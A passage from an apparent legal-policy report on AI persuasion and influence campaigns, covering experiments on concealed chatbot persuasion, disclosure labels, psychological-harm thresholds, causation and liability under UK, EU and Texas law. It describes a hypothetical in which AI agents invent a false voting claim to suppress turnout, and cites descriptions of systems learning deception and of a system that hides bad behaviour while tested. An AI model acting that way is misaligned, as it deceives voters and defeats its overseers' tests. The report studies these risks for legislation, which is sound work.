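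The results count against any law that would treat a list of manipulative tactics as a measure of influence. But they don't show that manipulation adds nothing to honest persuasion, because the model concealed its goal in both versions, so both groups were manipulated under the hidden-influence test. For ethical reasons, the study also avoided real harm by using fictitious funds and supplements and small sums of money. Authorities therefore can't use it to determine when a technique becomes likely to cause "significant harm". Akbulut and colleagues also didn't test the use of AI to write material for an influence campaign.

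A shopping experiment came closer to isolating concealment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly picked a fifth of the e-books in a catalogue at random for promotion, then had 2,012 people choose one using either a search engine or a chatbot. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column of the table shows the scores for those answers, with people who noticed nothing counted as zero.

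| How participants chose | Picked a promoted book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed promoted books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

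Concealment made the chatbot less effective, presumably because it had to be subtler, but it also made the chatbot much harder to catch. An operator who fears exposure might accept that tradeoff. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, most people who had chosen to keep their book over a dollar still kept it. That could mean the chatbot had found them a book they liked, or that the choice mattered too little to reconsider. Either way, people are likely to defend a political opinion more strongly than their choice of a free e-book.

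### Whether disclosure changes the effect

In the week before the AI Act's disclosure rule for chatbots took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether telling people that they are talking to AI weakens its influence. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot was the same for everyone and had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Only the notice on the screen varied:

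- With no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.
- With a prominent label that said the content was AI-generated, it rose by 13.1 points, which was practically the same.
- With the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, it rose by 6.3 points.

Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it, but it failed, probably because it gave them no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the one without a label, knew they had talked to an AI. The instructions did give people new information, and those who had read them argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted heavier penalties for the campaign.

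Disclosing a persuader's purpose may not always halve the effect. In the shopping experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books, and the warning made no significant difference. Shoppers may care less about a sponsor's motives than voters do, or the warning may have been too mild, since it didn't quote an order to persuade and conceal, as the political notice did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of their notice worked, because participants saw it as a whole. They also chose issues on which people had proved easy to persuade. Finally, people may stop reading such notices once they are common.

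Their experiment is also of little help in understanding fake accounts on social media, where readers often don't know they are dealing with AI. A label there would at least give them new information. But according to earlier research that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite, conversations persuade people about equally whether they think they are talking to a human or an AI. If so, the particular lie behind a synthetic persona, such as that it is a nurse or an old friend, may matter more than the fact that software writes the messages.

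### What the experiments mean for a legal test

A test based on bypassing reason would miss much of the influence in these studies. A chatbot that makes 37 checkable claims in one conversation is doing what people expect of a good advocate, and its operator could point out that the listener was free to check them all. A prosecutor might answer that so many claims overwhelm people. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility in their 2026 study because long, instant replies may give people less chance to question what they read. Sunstein's test could cover such a case. But attitudes formed without much thought usually fade faster, and the AI's effect lasted at least as well as the human persuaders'.

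The 2026 study also offers three explanations for why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little weight, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The first two are ordinary persuasion. In the third, the long list exploits a mental shortcut, which is manipulation under Google DeepMind's definition. The data can't show which explanation is right, and a court couldn't tell from a single transcript either. The broad definition of "subliminal" has a similar problem, because nobody can be aware of how an influence works if the researchers who study it don't know.

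A test based on false statements would cover part of the problem, and courts have long experience with it. It would apply even to a chatbot that openly admits what it is and whom it works for. Listeners are bad at noticing errors themselves, which strengthens the case for such a rule. But in the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones, so an operator who removed every error might lose very little influence. The rule would not affect the personas that share only accurate articles.

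Concealment covers those personas, and the disclosure experiment suggests what the law should require people to reveal. Hiding the chatbot's purpose mattered, but hiding the fact that it was a machine did not, partly because that was hardly hidden. Researchers can therefore test the European Commission's idea that people might decide differently if they knew about an influence, by comparing people who know the purpose with people who don't. The difference in that experiment was almost seven points, but this is an average across hundreds of people and doesn't prove that any particular person would have decided differently. Some of the difference may also come from irritation at the campaign, which could lead people to reject good arguments along with bad ones.

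A concealment test wouldn't cover a campaign that declares its purpose and then misleads people with false claims, so a legislature that wants to prohibit both would need a rule on deception as well. The test's practical advantage is that a violation can be easier to prove. In the political disclosure experiment, the chatbot's instructions included the order to conceal. If investigators obtain similar instructions from a real operator, they can prove the concealment without having to show that the messages bypassed anyone's reason or exploited a weakness.

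## How much psychological harm counts, and can it be proved?

A concealment test would let a prosecutor ignore what a message did to its readers. Laws based on harm don't allow that, and they vary widely in how much harm they require, as four thresholds from English and American law show. Three are in force, and the fourth comes from *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021), a report by the Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales.

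| Threshold, from low to high | Law | Maximum sentence | Must the harm happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Non-trivial psychological or physical harm" | UK false communications offence (2023) | 6 months or 51 weeks in England and Wales, depending on the date of the offence | No, but the sender must intend it |
| "Serious distress" | Law Commission proposal (2021) | 2 years | No, but it must be likely and the sender must intend it |
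| "Recognisable psychiatric illness" | English offences of causing bodily harm | 5 years, or life if the offender intended really serious harm | Yes |
| "Prolonged mental harm" | US torture statute | 20 years, or life or death if the victim dies | Not if the torturer specifically intended it, in the US Justice Department's view |

No published judgment yet shows where the AI Act's "significant harm" or the serious damage to health in France's new subjection offence falls on this scale.

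### Non-trivial harm

Section 179 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 (*Part 10 Communications offences*) makes it an offence for someone to send information they know to be false, without reasonable excuse, if they intend it to cause non-trivial harm to a likely audience. The audience includes anyone who could foreseeably see the message after other people share it. The offence has been in force since 31 January 2024, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences*.

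The older law made it a crime to send a knowingly false message in order to cause "annoyance, inconvenience, or needless anxiety". Woods and Antoniou explain in *The Communications Offences under the OSB (Part 10)* that the Law Commission thought this set the bar too low, and they read the new requirement of "non-trivial" harm as raising it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the Act doesn't define the phrase, and thinks the offence may cover a wider range of intended harm than before. Both may be right, since annoyance no longer counts but physical harm now does. A fairly low threshold is easier to defend here than in most offences because the prosecutor must also prove a deliberate lie.

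The prosecutor needs evidence of what the sender knew and intended, but doesn't need evidence that anyone suffered. During the English riots of August 2024, Dimitrie Stoica told 700 followers on a TikTok livestream that far-right rioters were chasing him through Derby. The police said there had been no disorder. BBC News' *TikToker jailed over hoax riot claim* reports that he was jailed for three months after pleading guilty to the offence. His plea meant the court didn't have to decide how much fear is more than trivial. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group, counted only 23 prosecutions by about early 2025, which gave judges few chances to settle the question.

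An operator who invents a massacre to terrify a town could be guilty under section 179. But most influence operations aim to win votes or create distrust, and an operator who doesn't intend to cause psychological harm falls outside the offence, even if the operation's personas tell many lies.

### Serious distress

The Law Commission wanted a new offence to replace the existing ones of sending "grossly offensive" or indecent messages. Those words make jurors rely on their own taste. They can cover satire or consensual sexting, but may not cover frightening someone by sending them photographs secretly taken of them. Under the proposal, a message would have to be likely to cause psychological harm "amounting at least to serious distress", and the sender would have to intend that harm. The Commission explained that "serious" meant "a big, sizeable harm", not just a more than trivial one.

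The Commission considered and rejected two higher thresholds. Requiring a "recognised medical condition", as the test that can reduce murder to manslaughter does, would exclude messages that badly disrupt a victim's daily life without making them ill. The Commission also thought requiring a substantial effect on daily activities would be too strict. But it didn't want a much lower threshold either, because people send nearly three quarters of a million WhatsApp messages every second and the criminal law can deal with only the worst.

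A court could find serious distress without hearing from a doctor. The Commission suggested guidance based on the factors New Zealand's courts use, which are how intense the distress is, how long it lasts and how it shows. Higson-Bliss, in *Prosecuting Communication Offences*, says New Zealand's 2015 law on harmful digital communications inspired the whole proposal. Barristers who responded to the consultation mentioned effects on sleep, appetite and everyday activities. Alisdair Gillespie, a law professor, warned against copying the threshold in one New Zealand case. The victim in that case had been unfit for work and upset for a long time, which few victims of a single message could show.

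The Commission required likely harm rather than actual harm partly because senders should be able to tell, when they send a message, whether they are committing a crime. A sender also should not escape liability because the victim is resilient or deletes the message unread. Another professor, Jacob Rowbottom, noted that this approach "avoids difficult questions of causation and media effects". Gillespie replied that it is still hard to prove that a message was likely to cause such severe distress.

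The government dropped the offence in November 2022 over concerns about free expression but kept section 179. English law therefore now applies the lower threshold to deliberate lies and has no general offence of causing serious distress by message.

### Psychiatric illness

English judges set a higher threshold for violent offences. The Offences Against the Person Act 1861 punishes people who cause "bodily harm", and in the 1990s the courts had to decide whether that could include an injury to the mind.

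In the Court of Appeal case *Regina v Mike Chan Fook* (1993), Chan-Fook suspected a French student in London of stealing his fiancée's engagement ring. He questioned the student aggressively, dragged him upstairs and locked him in his room. The student tried to escape down a rope of bedsheets, fell and broke his wrist. Prosecutors argued that even if Chan-Fook had never hit him, the student's terror was itself actual bodily harm, and the trial judge let the jury convict on that basis.

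The Court of Appeal accepted that the body includes the nervous system and the brain, so a psychiatric injury can be bodily harm. But it quashed the conviction because bodily harm doesn't include "mere emotions such as fear or distress", and no expert had testified that the student suffered anything more. The judges also wanted to keep simple assault, which includes making somebody fear immediate violence, separate from the more serious offence. If fear counted as bodily harm, many simple assaults would automatically become that offence.

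The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, approved this approach in *Regina v. Burstow, Regina v. Ireland* (1997). Neither man had used physical violence. Ireland had made silent telephone calls to three women, mostly at night, and Burstow had stalked a woman until she developed a severe depressive illness. Lord Steyn distinguished anxiety and depressive disorders from "simple states of fear, or problems in coping with every day life", and left it to psychiatrists to draw the line in each case. An operator whose AI personas drove a journalist into severe clinical depression could therefore be guilty of inflicting grievous bodily harm, provided the operator foresaw at least some psychiatric injury.

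This threshold is clear, but it can be harsh on victims. In a later case, a woman killed herself after abuse by her husband, and the prosecution tried unsuccessfully to rely on psychological harm that fell short of a recognised illness. LCCSA's *R v D* (2006), a summary from a London solicitors' association, records the Court of Appeal's view that any "elasticity" in the threshold would create uncertainty about what the 1861 Act covers.

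### Prolonged mental harm

The U.S. Code's *Torture* chapter applies to people who act with official authority and torture someone in their custody outside the United States. It defines severe mental suffering as "prolonged mental harm" that results from one of four causes:

- severe physical pain, whether inflicted or only threatened
- mind-altering drugs or other procedures meant to "disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality", or a threat to use them
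- a threat of imminent death
- a threat that another person will imminently suffer death, severe pain or such procedures.

The list was meant to provide legal certainty. According to a 2004 opinion on the definition of torture by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, officials had told the Senate that the UN convention against torture was too vague about mental suffering to support a criminal offence, so they named the causes. The office also rejected a suggestion in an earlier government memorandum that the harm must last "months or even years". The harm has to last for some time, and post-traumatic stress disorder could qualify, but a diagnosis isn't essential.

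Judges in civil cases under a similar definition have looked for lasting symptoms. One court found that four survivors of beatings during the Bosnian war, who still had anxiety, nightmares or flashbacks years later and had trouble working, had suffered mental torture. Another rejected a claim by people whom gunmen had held overnight and repeatedly threatened with death, because they hadn't alleged any lasting harm.

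An influence operation is very unlikely to meet this definition, if only because its audience isn't in anyone's custody. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows that a legislature can make a vague harm more definite by specifying what must cause it.

### Whether influence operations cause these harms

The evidence of distress is strongest for abuse aimed at a particular person. The Law Commission cites a 2011 survey in which the most common reactions to cyber-harassment were distress, at 94.1%, and fear, at 80.9%. The survey wasn't about influence operations, and it doesn't show how many of these people were seriously distressed or ill. But it suggests that a swarm of personas tormenting a journalist would usually cause distress, which a court could assess as it would in any other case.

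Effects on a general audience look much smaller. In 2014 Adam Kramer and colleagues published an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw for a week. When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. That drop is too small to count as distress under any of the four thresholds.

Frightening material may do more harm. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Alison Holman and colleagues surveyed 4,675 American adults. Those who had followed the coverage for six or more hours a day reported more symptoms of acute stress than those directly exposed to the attack. But people who were already anxious may have watched more, and the coverage was of a real bombing. A campaign of invented attacks might frighten people just as much while they believed it.

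Studies of beliefs and votes point in different directions. Christopher Bail and colleagues followed 1,239 American Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and found no substantial change on six political measures among those who had interacted with Russian accounts. Robert Bond and colleagues found a small effect when they tested messages on 61 million Facebook users on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. People who saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted were 0.39 percentage points more likely to vote than people who saw no reminder. The researchers estimated that the message produced about 340,000 extra votes, including votes by friends of people who saw it. This shows that a brief message can shift turnout slightly across a very large population, but not that a hidden campaign would work, because the message was honest and openly came from Facebook.

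Lahmann and colleagues explain why the effects of real campaigns are so uncertain. Little consistent data follows the same people over time, people tend to accept information that fits what they already believe, and changed attitudes often don't lead to changed behaviour. Other causes are usually present too. In Romania, many voters already despised the main parties. None of the studies above followed people who had spent months confiding in a synthetic persona, and those people might suffer the most serious harm.

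### A campaign that changes 10,000 decisions

Suppose a campaign reaches 2,000,000 people and raises the number who abstain from voting from 400,000 (20%) to 410,000 (20.5%). If it didn't also provoke anyone into voting, it changed 10,000 decisions. The chance that it caused any one abstainer to stay at home is then 10,000 divided by 410,000, or about 2.4%.

That figure is a minimum. If the campaign kept 30,000 people at home but provoked 20,000 others into voting, the totals would be the same, but the chance that it kept any given abstainer at home would be about 7.3%.

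A rule that requires an identified victim fails in either case. Nobody can tell the 10,000 people the campaign kept at home from the 400,000 who would have stayed there anyway, and each abstainer probably belongs to the larger group. A civil court normally asks whether the campaign was more likely than not the cause. For statistics alone to put that probability at 50%, the campaign would have to double abstention to 40%. Some American courts have used similar arithmetic in claims about toxic chemicals. In a criminal trial, statistics alone would hardly ever be enough. Even if all 2,000,000 people stayed at home, 400,000 of them would have done so regardless, so the probability that the campaign caused any one person to abstain would be only 80%.

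Evidence about individuals can help prove an operation's effect. For example, a woman might have cancelled her lift to the polling station minutes after a synthetic persona told her that the station had closed. Private conversations with AI personas leave transcripts, so such evidence may become more common. A prosecutor might then prove the effect on a few dozen people, which would be enough for a conviction but would cover only a small part of what the campaign did.

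A rule on likely effects can deal with the whole campaign, because it is based on what the operator could expect when launching it. On these figures, each reader has a 1 in 200 chance of being put off voting, but the campaign is practically certain to put off thousands. The operator therefore loses if the court must decide whether the campaign was likely to affect some of its audience, but wins if the court must decide whether any given reader was likely to be affected, since nobody would call 0.5% likely. The Law Commission's definition of a likely audience, "someone" who was likely to see the message, leaves the choice between these tests open to argument. Section 179 deals with a similar problem more clearly, by providing that the sender need not have intended to harm any particular person.

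An authority would still need evidence that the campaign was likely to have this effect, and in a real case it wouldn't have the 20.5% figure. A researcher would need about 100,000 people who saw the campaign and another 100,000 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point by the usual statistical standard. Bail and colleagues had 1,239 people. A study of that size could easily miss the effect of a campaign that had prevented 10,000 votes, so finding no effect is weak evidence that a campaign was harmless, and it isn't evidence of harm. The authority would have to rely on experiments with similar messages, or on the operator's own records of which wordings kept people at home.

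Lahmann and colleagues argue that while the evidence remains this uncertain, states can justify intervening only under the precautionary principle, which allows action against a serious risk before anyone has proved the harm. They add that any measure must have a basis in law and be strictly proportionate. Their argument concerns government systems that monitor or counter campaigns, but it applies even more strongly to prison sentences. A rule based on likely effects would also have to require a wrongful method such as deception. Otherwise it would apply to an opposition party that openly urged its supporters to boycott an unfair election.

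### Whether damage to an election is psychological harm

The 10,000 abstainers may feel no distress, and some may be glad they avoided the queue. But if 8,000 of them would have voted for the losing candidate and 2,000 for the winner, the campaign shifted the margin by 6,000 votes in the winner's favor. In a close race, that could decide the result for everyone, including people who never saw a message.

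Damage to an election could be called psychological harm because the campaign caused it by changing people's minds. Gillespie wanted the Law Commission to include harm to society in its definition. A broad reading would let prosecutors use existing offences, and it would fit the view that damage to an election can matter more than one person's brief distress.

The argument against extending "psychological harm" to cover harm to elections is stronger. Witnesses can describe a victim's lost sleep and a psychiatrist can diagnose depression, but nobody can examine an electorate this way. If courts extended the term, its meaning would also become less certain in ordinary cases about harassment and threats. Either harm can also occur without the other, since lies can change a result without upsetting anyone and threats can terrify thousands of people who still vote as they had planned. The Law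 Commission separated the two when it began its work. SCL's *Law Commission proposes changes to communication offences* lists "wider societal harms" as a separate category from psychological and emotional ones.

A legislature that treats damage to collective decisions as a separate harm must still define it narrowly. Lahmann and colleagues point out that under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may not restrict false information merely to prevent a vague "public harm". The restriction must protect something more tangible, such as national security or the rights of others. Protecting other people's right to vote is a better justification than protecting "democracy" in general, because a court can assess whether a campaign was likely to stop people from voting.

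Some campaigns would cause both fear and lost votes. If an operator's personas falsely reported gunmen at polling stations, the reports would frighten many voters and keep some at home. Section 179 could apply to the fear if the operator intended it, but a prosecutor would need a separate election offence for the lost votes.

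## Whose intention counts when an AI system chooses the words?

Suppose a political consultant tells a group of AI agents to lower turnout in a district where most people support the other side. The agents post as local residents, try out different messages and repeat whatever people share most. One agent falsely writes that officials at polling stations are checking voters for unpaid fines. The claim spreads quickly, the other agents copy it, and thousands of voters see it. The consultant never reads the claim and looks only at a daily chart of how many people say they won't vote.

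It is hard to find anyone who knew the story was false. The consultant knew the aim was to lower turnout, but that isn't a crime in itself, since a party may openly call for a boycott. The company that developed the AI model knew that models sometimes invent things but had never heard of this campaign. The agents produced the false story, but they have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. *AI and the Law* (2025), a Law Commission discussion paper about England and Wales, warns of "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm and no person or company is liable.

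### Knowing that a statement is false

If the consultant works for a foreign government, the British offence of foreign interference could apply. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, a statement is a misrepresentation only if the person making it "knows or intends" that it is false or misleading. The consultant didn't know about the story, and would have intended a falsehood only if they had, for example, told the agents to lie whenever lying worked. Recklessness about the effect on the election is enough, but recklessness about whether the statement is false is not, so a consultant who doesn't care whether the agents lie could escape this part of the offence.

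The prosecutor could rely on the agents' false identities instead. The consultant knew the agents weren't local residents, and the pretence mattered because a claim about a polling station is more believable from somebody who lives nearby. This argument would fail if the consultant had labelled the accounts as AI run by the campaign.

The Act also applies to people who join a wider campaign and expect "a person other than" themselves to do the deceiving. This helps prosecute an operator who relies on human staff, but it probably doesn't cover one who works only with AI agents, because software isn't a person in English law. The prosecutor would then have to treat the agents' posts as the operator's own statements. That seems reasonable, though no court appears to have decided the point.

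Canada's offence of making false statements about voting and the UK's false communications offence also require knowledge that the statement is false. Such rules give operators a reason not to read what their AI agents write.

### Taking the risk of a falsehood

A recklessness rule covers some of the operators who choose not to check what their AI systems write. Section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012 punishes people who knowingly or recklessly make false statements to induce somebody to enter into certain financial agreements. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that false statements persuade more of them, while no employee checks the messages. The company's knowledge would be difficult to prove, because a company is generally guilty only if the law can attribute a particular person's actions and state of mind to it. To prove recklessness,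 the prosecutor would have to show that the company knew the system might send false statements and unreasonably took that risk. The Law Commission thinks this could also be difficult if the risk seemed remote given how the company had developed and trained the system.

The consultant has a weaker defence. A court can weigh the risk of automating replies to investors against its ordinary business purpose, but it is hard to think of a good reason to risk lying to people to stop them voting. The risk is also well known, since accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. However, recklessness in English law depends on what the consultant actually realised, not on what a sensible person would have. The prosecutor would need evidence such as a warning from the software supplier, false posts in an earlier campaign, or a decision to switch off human review.

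Some lawyers would widen the meaning of intention instead. Krook describes Jeremy Bentham's example of a hunter who shoots at a deer, knowing he is also likely to hit King William II. On this view, the hunter indirectly intends to kill the king, and people who design an AI system indirectly intend the likely consequences they know about. English courts are stricter and let a jury infer intention from foresight only if the result was virtually certain and the accused knew it. A lie from the consultant's agents was likely but not virtually certain, so recklessness describes the consultant's fault better.

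### Aiming at a listed harm

The Texas rule depends only on what the AI system is meant to achieve. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since 1 January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" commit physical self-harm (including suicide), harm another person, or engage in criminal activity. A developer with that aim could break the rule even if the system told only the truth and persuaded nobody. The section is titled "Manipulation of Human Behavior", but its text doesn't mention deception, hidden influence or impaired judgement.

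The rule doesn't cover the consultant, because staying at home on election day is neither self-harm nor a crime. It would apply if the consultant had told the agents to encourage attacks on polling staff. If the agents had encouraged attacks without that instruction, the rule probably wouldn't apply, because nobody aimed at violence.

The original bill would also have banned manipulation that circumvents informed decision-making. Under the ban, an AI system "shall not intentionally use" deceptive trade practices. A court would have had to decide what it means for software to intend something, but the Texas Legislature left the ban out of the final law.

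Texas requires intention even though its penalties are only civil. They reach $200,000 for a violation that cannot be corrected, plus daily penalties if it continues. The attorney general must give the offender 60 days to correct a violation before suing, so the period for a notice sent in mid-September would end after a November election. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the law's future uncertain because the Trump administration wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

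A law based on purpose does little about a company that is careless. In October 2026 Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people into suicide. Smalley (2026), in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*, reports that the state brought the case under its deceptive trade practices laws. Such a claim depends on what OpenAI told consumers about safety, not on whether it intended to harm anyone.

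### Objective or effect

The EU's ban on manipulative techniques requires either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, so it doesn't depend on anyone's intention. According to the European Commission, the objective can be implicit, meaning that the system pursues it without anybody having programmed it. An authority can therefore examine what the consultant's agents did and the likely effect, without having to find a person who wanted to distort anyone's judgement.

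This approach suits behaviour that a system has learned. The European Commission notes that a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance, as happened when the consultant's agents repeated whatever people shared most. The Commission also describes a system that detects when someone is testing it, stops its bad behaviour and resumes it after the test. A developer could honestly report good test results for such a system.

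The exception for incidental manipulation protects providers who have taken suitable precautions, such as explaining the system's limits, giving users control over it and following industry standards. The European Commission doesn't explain how to recognise incidental behaviour. A sensible test would be whether the behaviour helps the system achieve its goal. A wrong opening time for a polling station is usually a mistake, but the story about fines spread because it served the goal the consultant had set. The separate exception for AI errors wouldn't apply either, because it doesn't cover elections.

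The Texas rule would not apply, no matter how the consultant handled the truth. Under the other three rules, the result depends on what the consultant did. The last column covers only the "objective or effect" condition, and the ban also requires significant harm.

| What the consultant did | Knew or intended the falsity | Was reckless about the falsity | Objective or effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the agents to lie if it helped | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
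| Gave only the goal, after seeing the agents lie in an earlier campaign | Probably no | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Gave only the goal, and didn't realise that agents might lie | No | No | Probably yes |
| Told the agents to be accurate, tested them and checked samples | No | No | Uncertain |

Krook concludes that the AI Act treats intention as reasonable foreseeability, and calls this circular because a developer then "intends" whatever it could have foreseen. The Commission avoids this problem by not requiring intention at all, but its reading gives the word "purposefully" in the Act little effect. A court might give the word more weight.

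### Manipulation that nobody intended

Cheong (2024), in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, defines AI manipulation as "subtle and covert influence" that AI systems exert on users' thoughts, decisions or beliefs without the users' full awareness. The definition deliberately leaves out intention. Many people shape a system's behaviour, including those who collect the data, train the model and deploy it, so its answers can push users in one direction without anyone intending it. The change in the user may be small and gradual, but it must come mainly from interacting with the AI system.

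Cheong cites an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about social media, some with suggestions from an AI writing assistant biased for or against it. The bias affected both what those people wrote and what they thought of social media afterwards. The researchers introduced the bias on purpose, but a similar bias from training data could presumably influence people in the same way.

Cheong explicitly excludes disinformation campaigns and other cases where malicious people use AI to deceive, so the definition doesn't cover the consultant. It would cover a chatbot whose training data led it to discourage users from voting. The effect on turnout might be just as large, even though nobody planned it.

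A criminal offence based on this definition would be far too broad, because the definition requires no harm and few people are fully aware of how a chatbot's wording affects them. Cheong instead suggests professional ethics rules for AI developers and review boards like those that approve academic research on people.

The main objection to criminal liability without intention or carelessness is that it is unjust. If a developer took every reasonable precaution and its model still misled people, there is nothing the developer should have done differently. Punishing it would treat it as a wrongdoer and give other developers no reason to take more care. Krook discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch to extend a few such offences to AI systems themselves, which have no reputation to lose unfairly. But this could make criminal punishment less meaningful, and in practice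 the system's owner would pay any fine.

Many countries punish businesses without proof of fault, such as for pollution or unsafe food. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Salabiaku v France* (1988) that states may do this within limits. That can justify a moderate fine on a company that chose a risky business, but it is a poor argument for imprisoning someone over words they never saw. The Law Commission points out that nobody is liable for some harms even when no AI is involved, so a legislature should ask whether a particular gap is unacceptable before filling it.

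### Operator, deployer and developer

The consultant may have hired an agency that used one company's agent software, which was built on another company's model. Each party controls something different.

The campaign's operator, here the consultant, chooses the goal and can limit the methods. Operators are therefore the most likely to have a guilty intention. If they designed the campaign so that nobody would check the posts, not having read them is a weak excuse.

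Under the AI Act, the deployer is whoever has authority over the system, which the European Commission takes to mean responsibility for deciding to deploy it and for how it is used. Here that is probably the agency, but a consultant who ran the agents directly would be both operator and deployer. The agency's employees are not separate deployers, and the agency remains responsible if it brings in contractors. It can't use the supplier's terms prohibiting political lies as a defence. A volunteer working from home might claim the exclusion for personal use, but the Commission doesn't regard criminal activity as purely personal.

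The developer usually knows the model best but knows the least about the campaign. The Commission expects providers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse before selling a system, and would divide responsibility according to who is best placed to prevent the harm. For example, the developer could train the model to refuse to write lies about voting, the software company could add a step where a person approves each message, and the agency could read the posts. Texas protects developers more. They aren't liable for another person's prohibited use of their system, or for violations they discover through their own testing. The testing rule gives companies a good reason to look for problems, but the rule on other people's misuse may leave no one to hold liable except an operator who is anonymous or abroad.

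Developers can also face civil claims. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The state is suing under product liability, negligence and unfair trade practices law, so it may not have to prove that OpenAI meant to manipulate anyone. But the case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, and a court might treat a developer differently when a customer uses its model to deceive other people.

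### Criminal liability for fault, regulation for foreseeable effects

A legislature could limit criminal liability to people who intended the deception or were reckless about it, and let a regulator deal with effects that a company should have foreseen. The consultant would then risk prison for telling the agents to lie, or for knowing they might and going ahead anyway. If the consultant hadn't realised the danger, the regulator could still order the campaign to stop and fine the agency for not checking its posts. This seems the best available approach, because it reserves the harshest penalties for people who made a blameworthy choice and makes it less profitable for agencies to leave posts unchecked.

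A rule based on foreseeable harm needs a limit on what counts as foreseeable. The Law Commission observes that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected", so a regulator could describe almost any harm as foreseeable in general terms. In negligence law, a company that took all reasonable precautions isn't liable even for foreseeable harm, and a regulatory rule should include the same defence.

Very large fines are another difficulty, because a court may treat them as criminal penalties. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that authorities can fine a company under EU data protection law only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. If the Court read the AI Act the same way, an authority could order a blameless company to withdraw its system but couldn't fine it.

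Regulators can also make a later prosecution easier by telling the consultant that the agents are spreading a false story. After that, the consultant can no longer claim to be unaware of the risk, and recklessness will be much easier to prove if the campaign continues unchanged.

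## Writing a precise definition for an AI-driven influence campaign

A regulator's warning may help to prove what the political consultant knew, but a prosecutor still needs a statute that describes what the consultant did. Its drafters must decide what conduct to prohibit, whether the operator must have hidden something, what mental element and result to require, how much harm is enough, whether a foreign state must be involved, how large the campaign must be, and whom to exempt. Narrower choices usually make the law clearer but let more operators escape liability.

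A deepfake from Ireland is a good test of these choices. The *Post Electoral Event Review* (2026) by Coimisiún Toghcháin, the Irish electoral commission, covers the presidential election of 24 October 2025. In the last week of the campaign, a video appeared that seemed to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. It included a fake news report from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. RTÉ says researchers found the video "highly convincing", unlike most of the AI content they had examined.

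*UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* (Ball, 2026) reports that the fake Connolly announced that the election was cancelled, and that the video urged her supporters not to vote. The video also claimed that her rival Heather Humphreys would "become the winner automatically", according to the Irish Examiner's *Disinformation, the electoral register, abuse of politicians*. It got tens of thousands of views on both Facebook and X, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. Connolly still won, and nobody appears to have publicly identified the person who made the video.

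### Naming the conduct

A drafter can define an AI-driven influence campaign by its effect on the audience ("manipulates"), by its technique ("subliminal"), or by an act that an outsider can observe, such as presenting an AI-run account as a real person.

"Manipulates" is the broadest and least clear of the possible terms. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as influence that "often operates covertly". That works for researchers, but "often" implies that open influence can also count, so a campaigner can't tell whether an open appeal to fear is legal.

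Naming a technique doesn't always make a definition more precise. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU law, compares three language versions of the European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. The English text referred to subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, the French to techniques acting on the unconscious, and the German to techniques that people don't consciously perceive. A French lawyer familiar with psychoanalysis might therefore apply the ban to techniques that act on hidden desires, while a German lawyer might apply it only to images and sounds that nobody notices.

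An observable act is the clearest option. Investigators can establish from account records that the "nurse in Leeds" doesn't exist, without assessing anyone's state of mind. But an operator can avoid the named act and achieve the same effect another way, for example by publishing slanted articles under real names.

A well-structured definition can still contain vague words. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) translated the Act's prohibitions into formal logic that theorem-proving software could reason with correctly. But many of the Act's phrases describe matters of degree. Software that can apply a ban on systems that cause significant harm still can't work out how much harm is significant.

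### What the operator has to hide

If the offence requires concealment, open campaigning stays legal and investigators know what evidence to look for. But the offence then misses open pressure such as guilt trips, so *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) warns against relying on covertness in every case.

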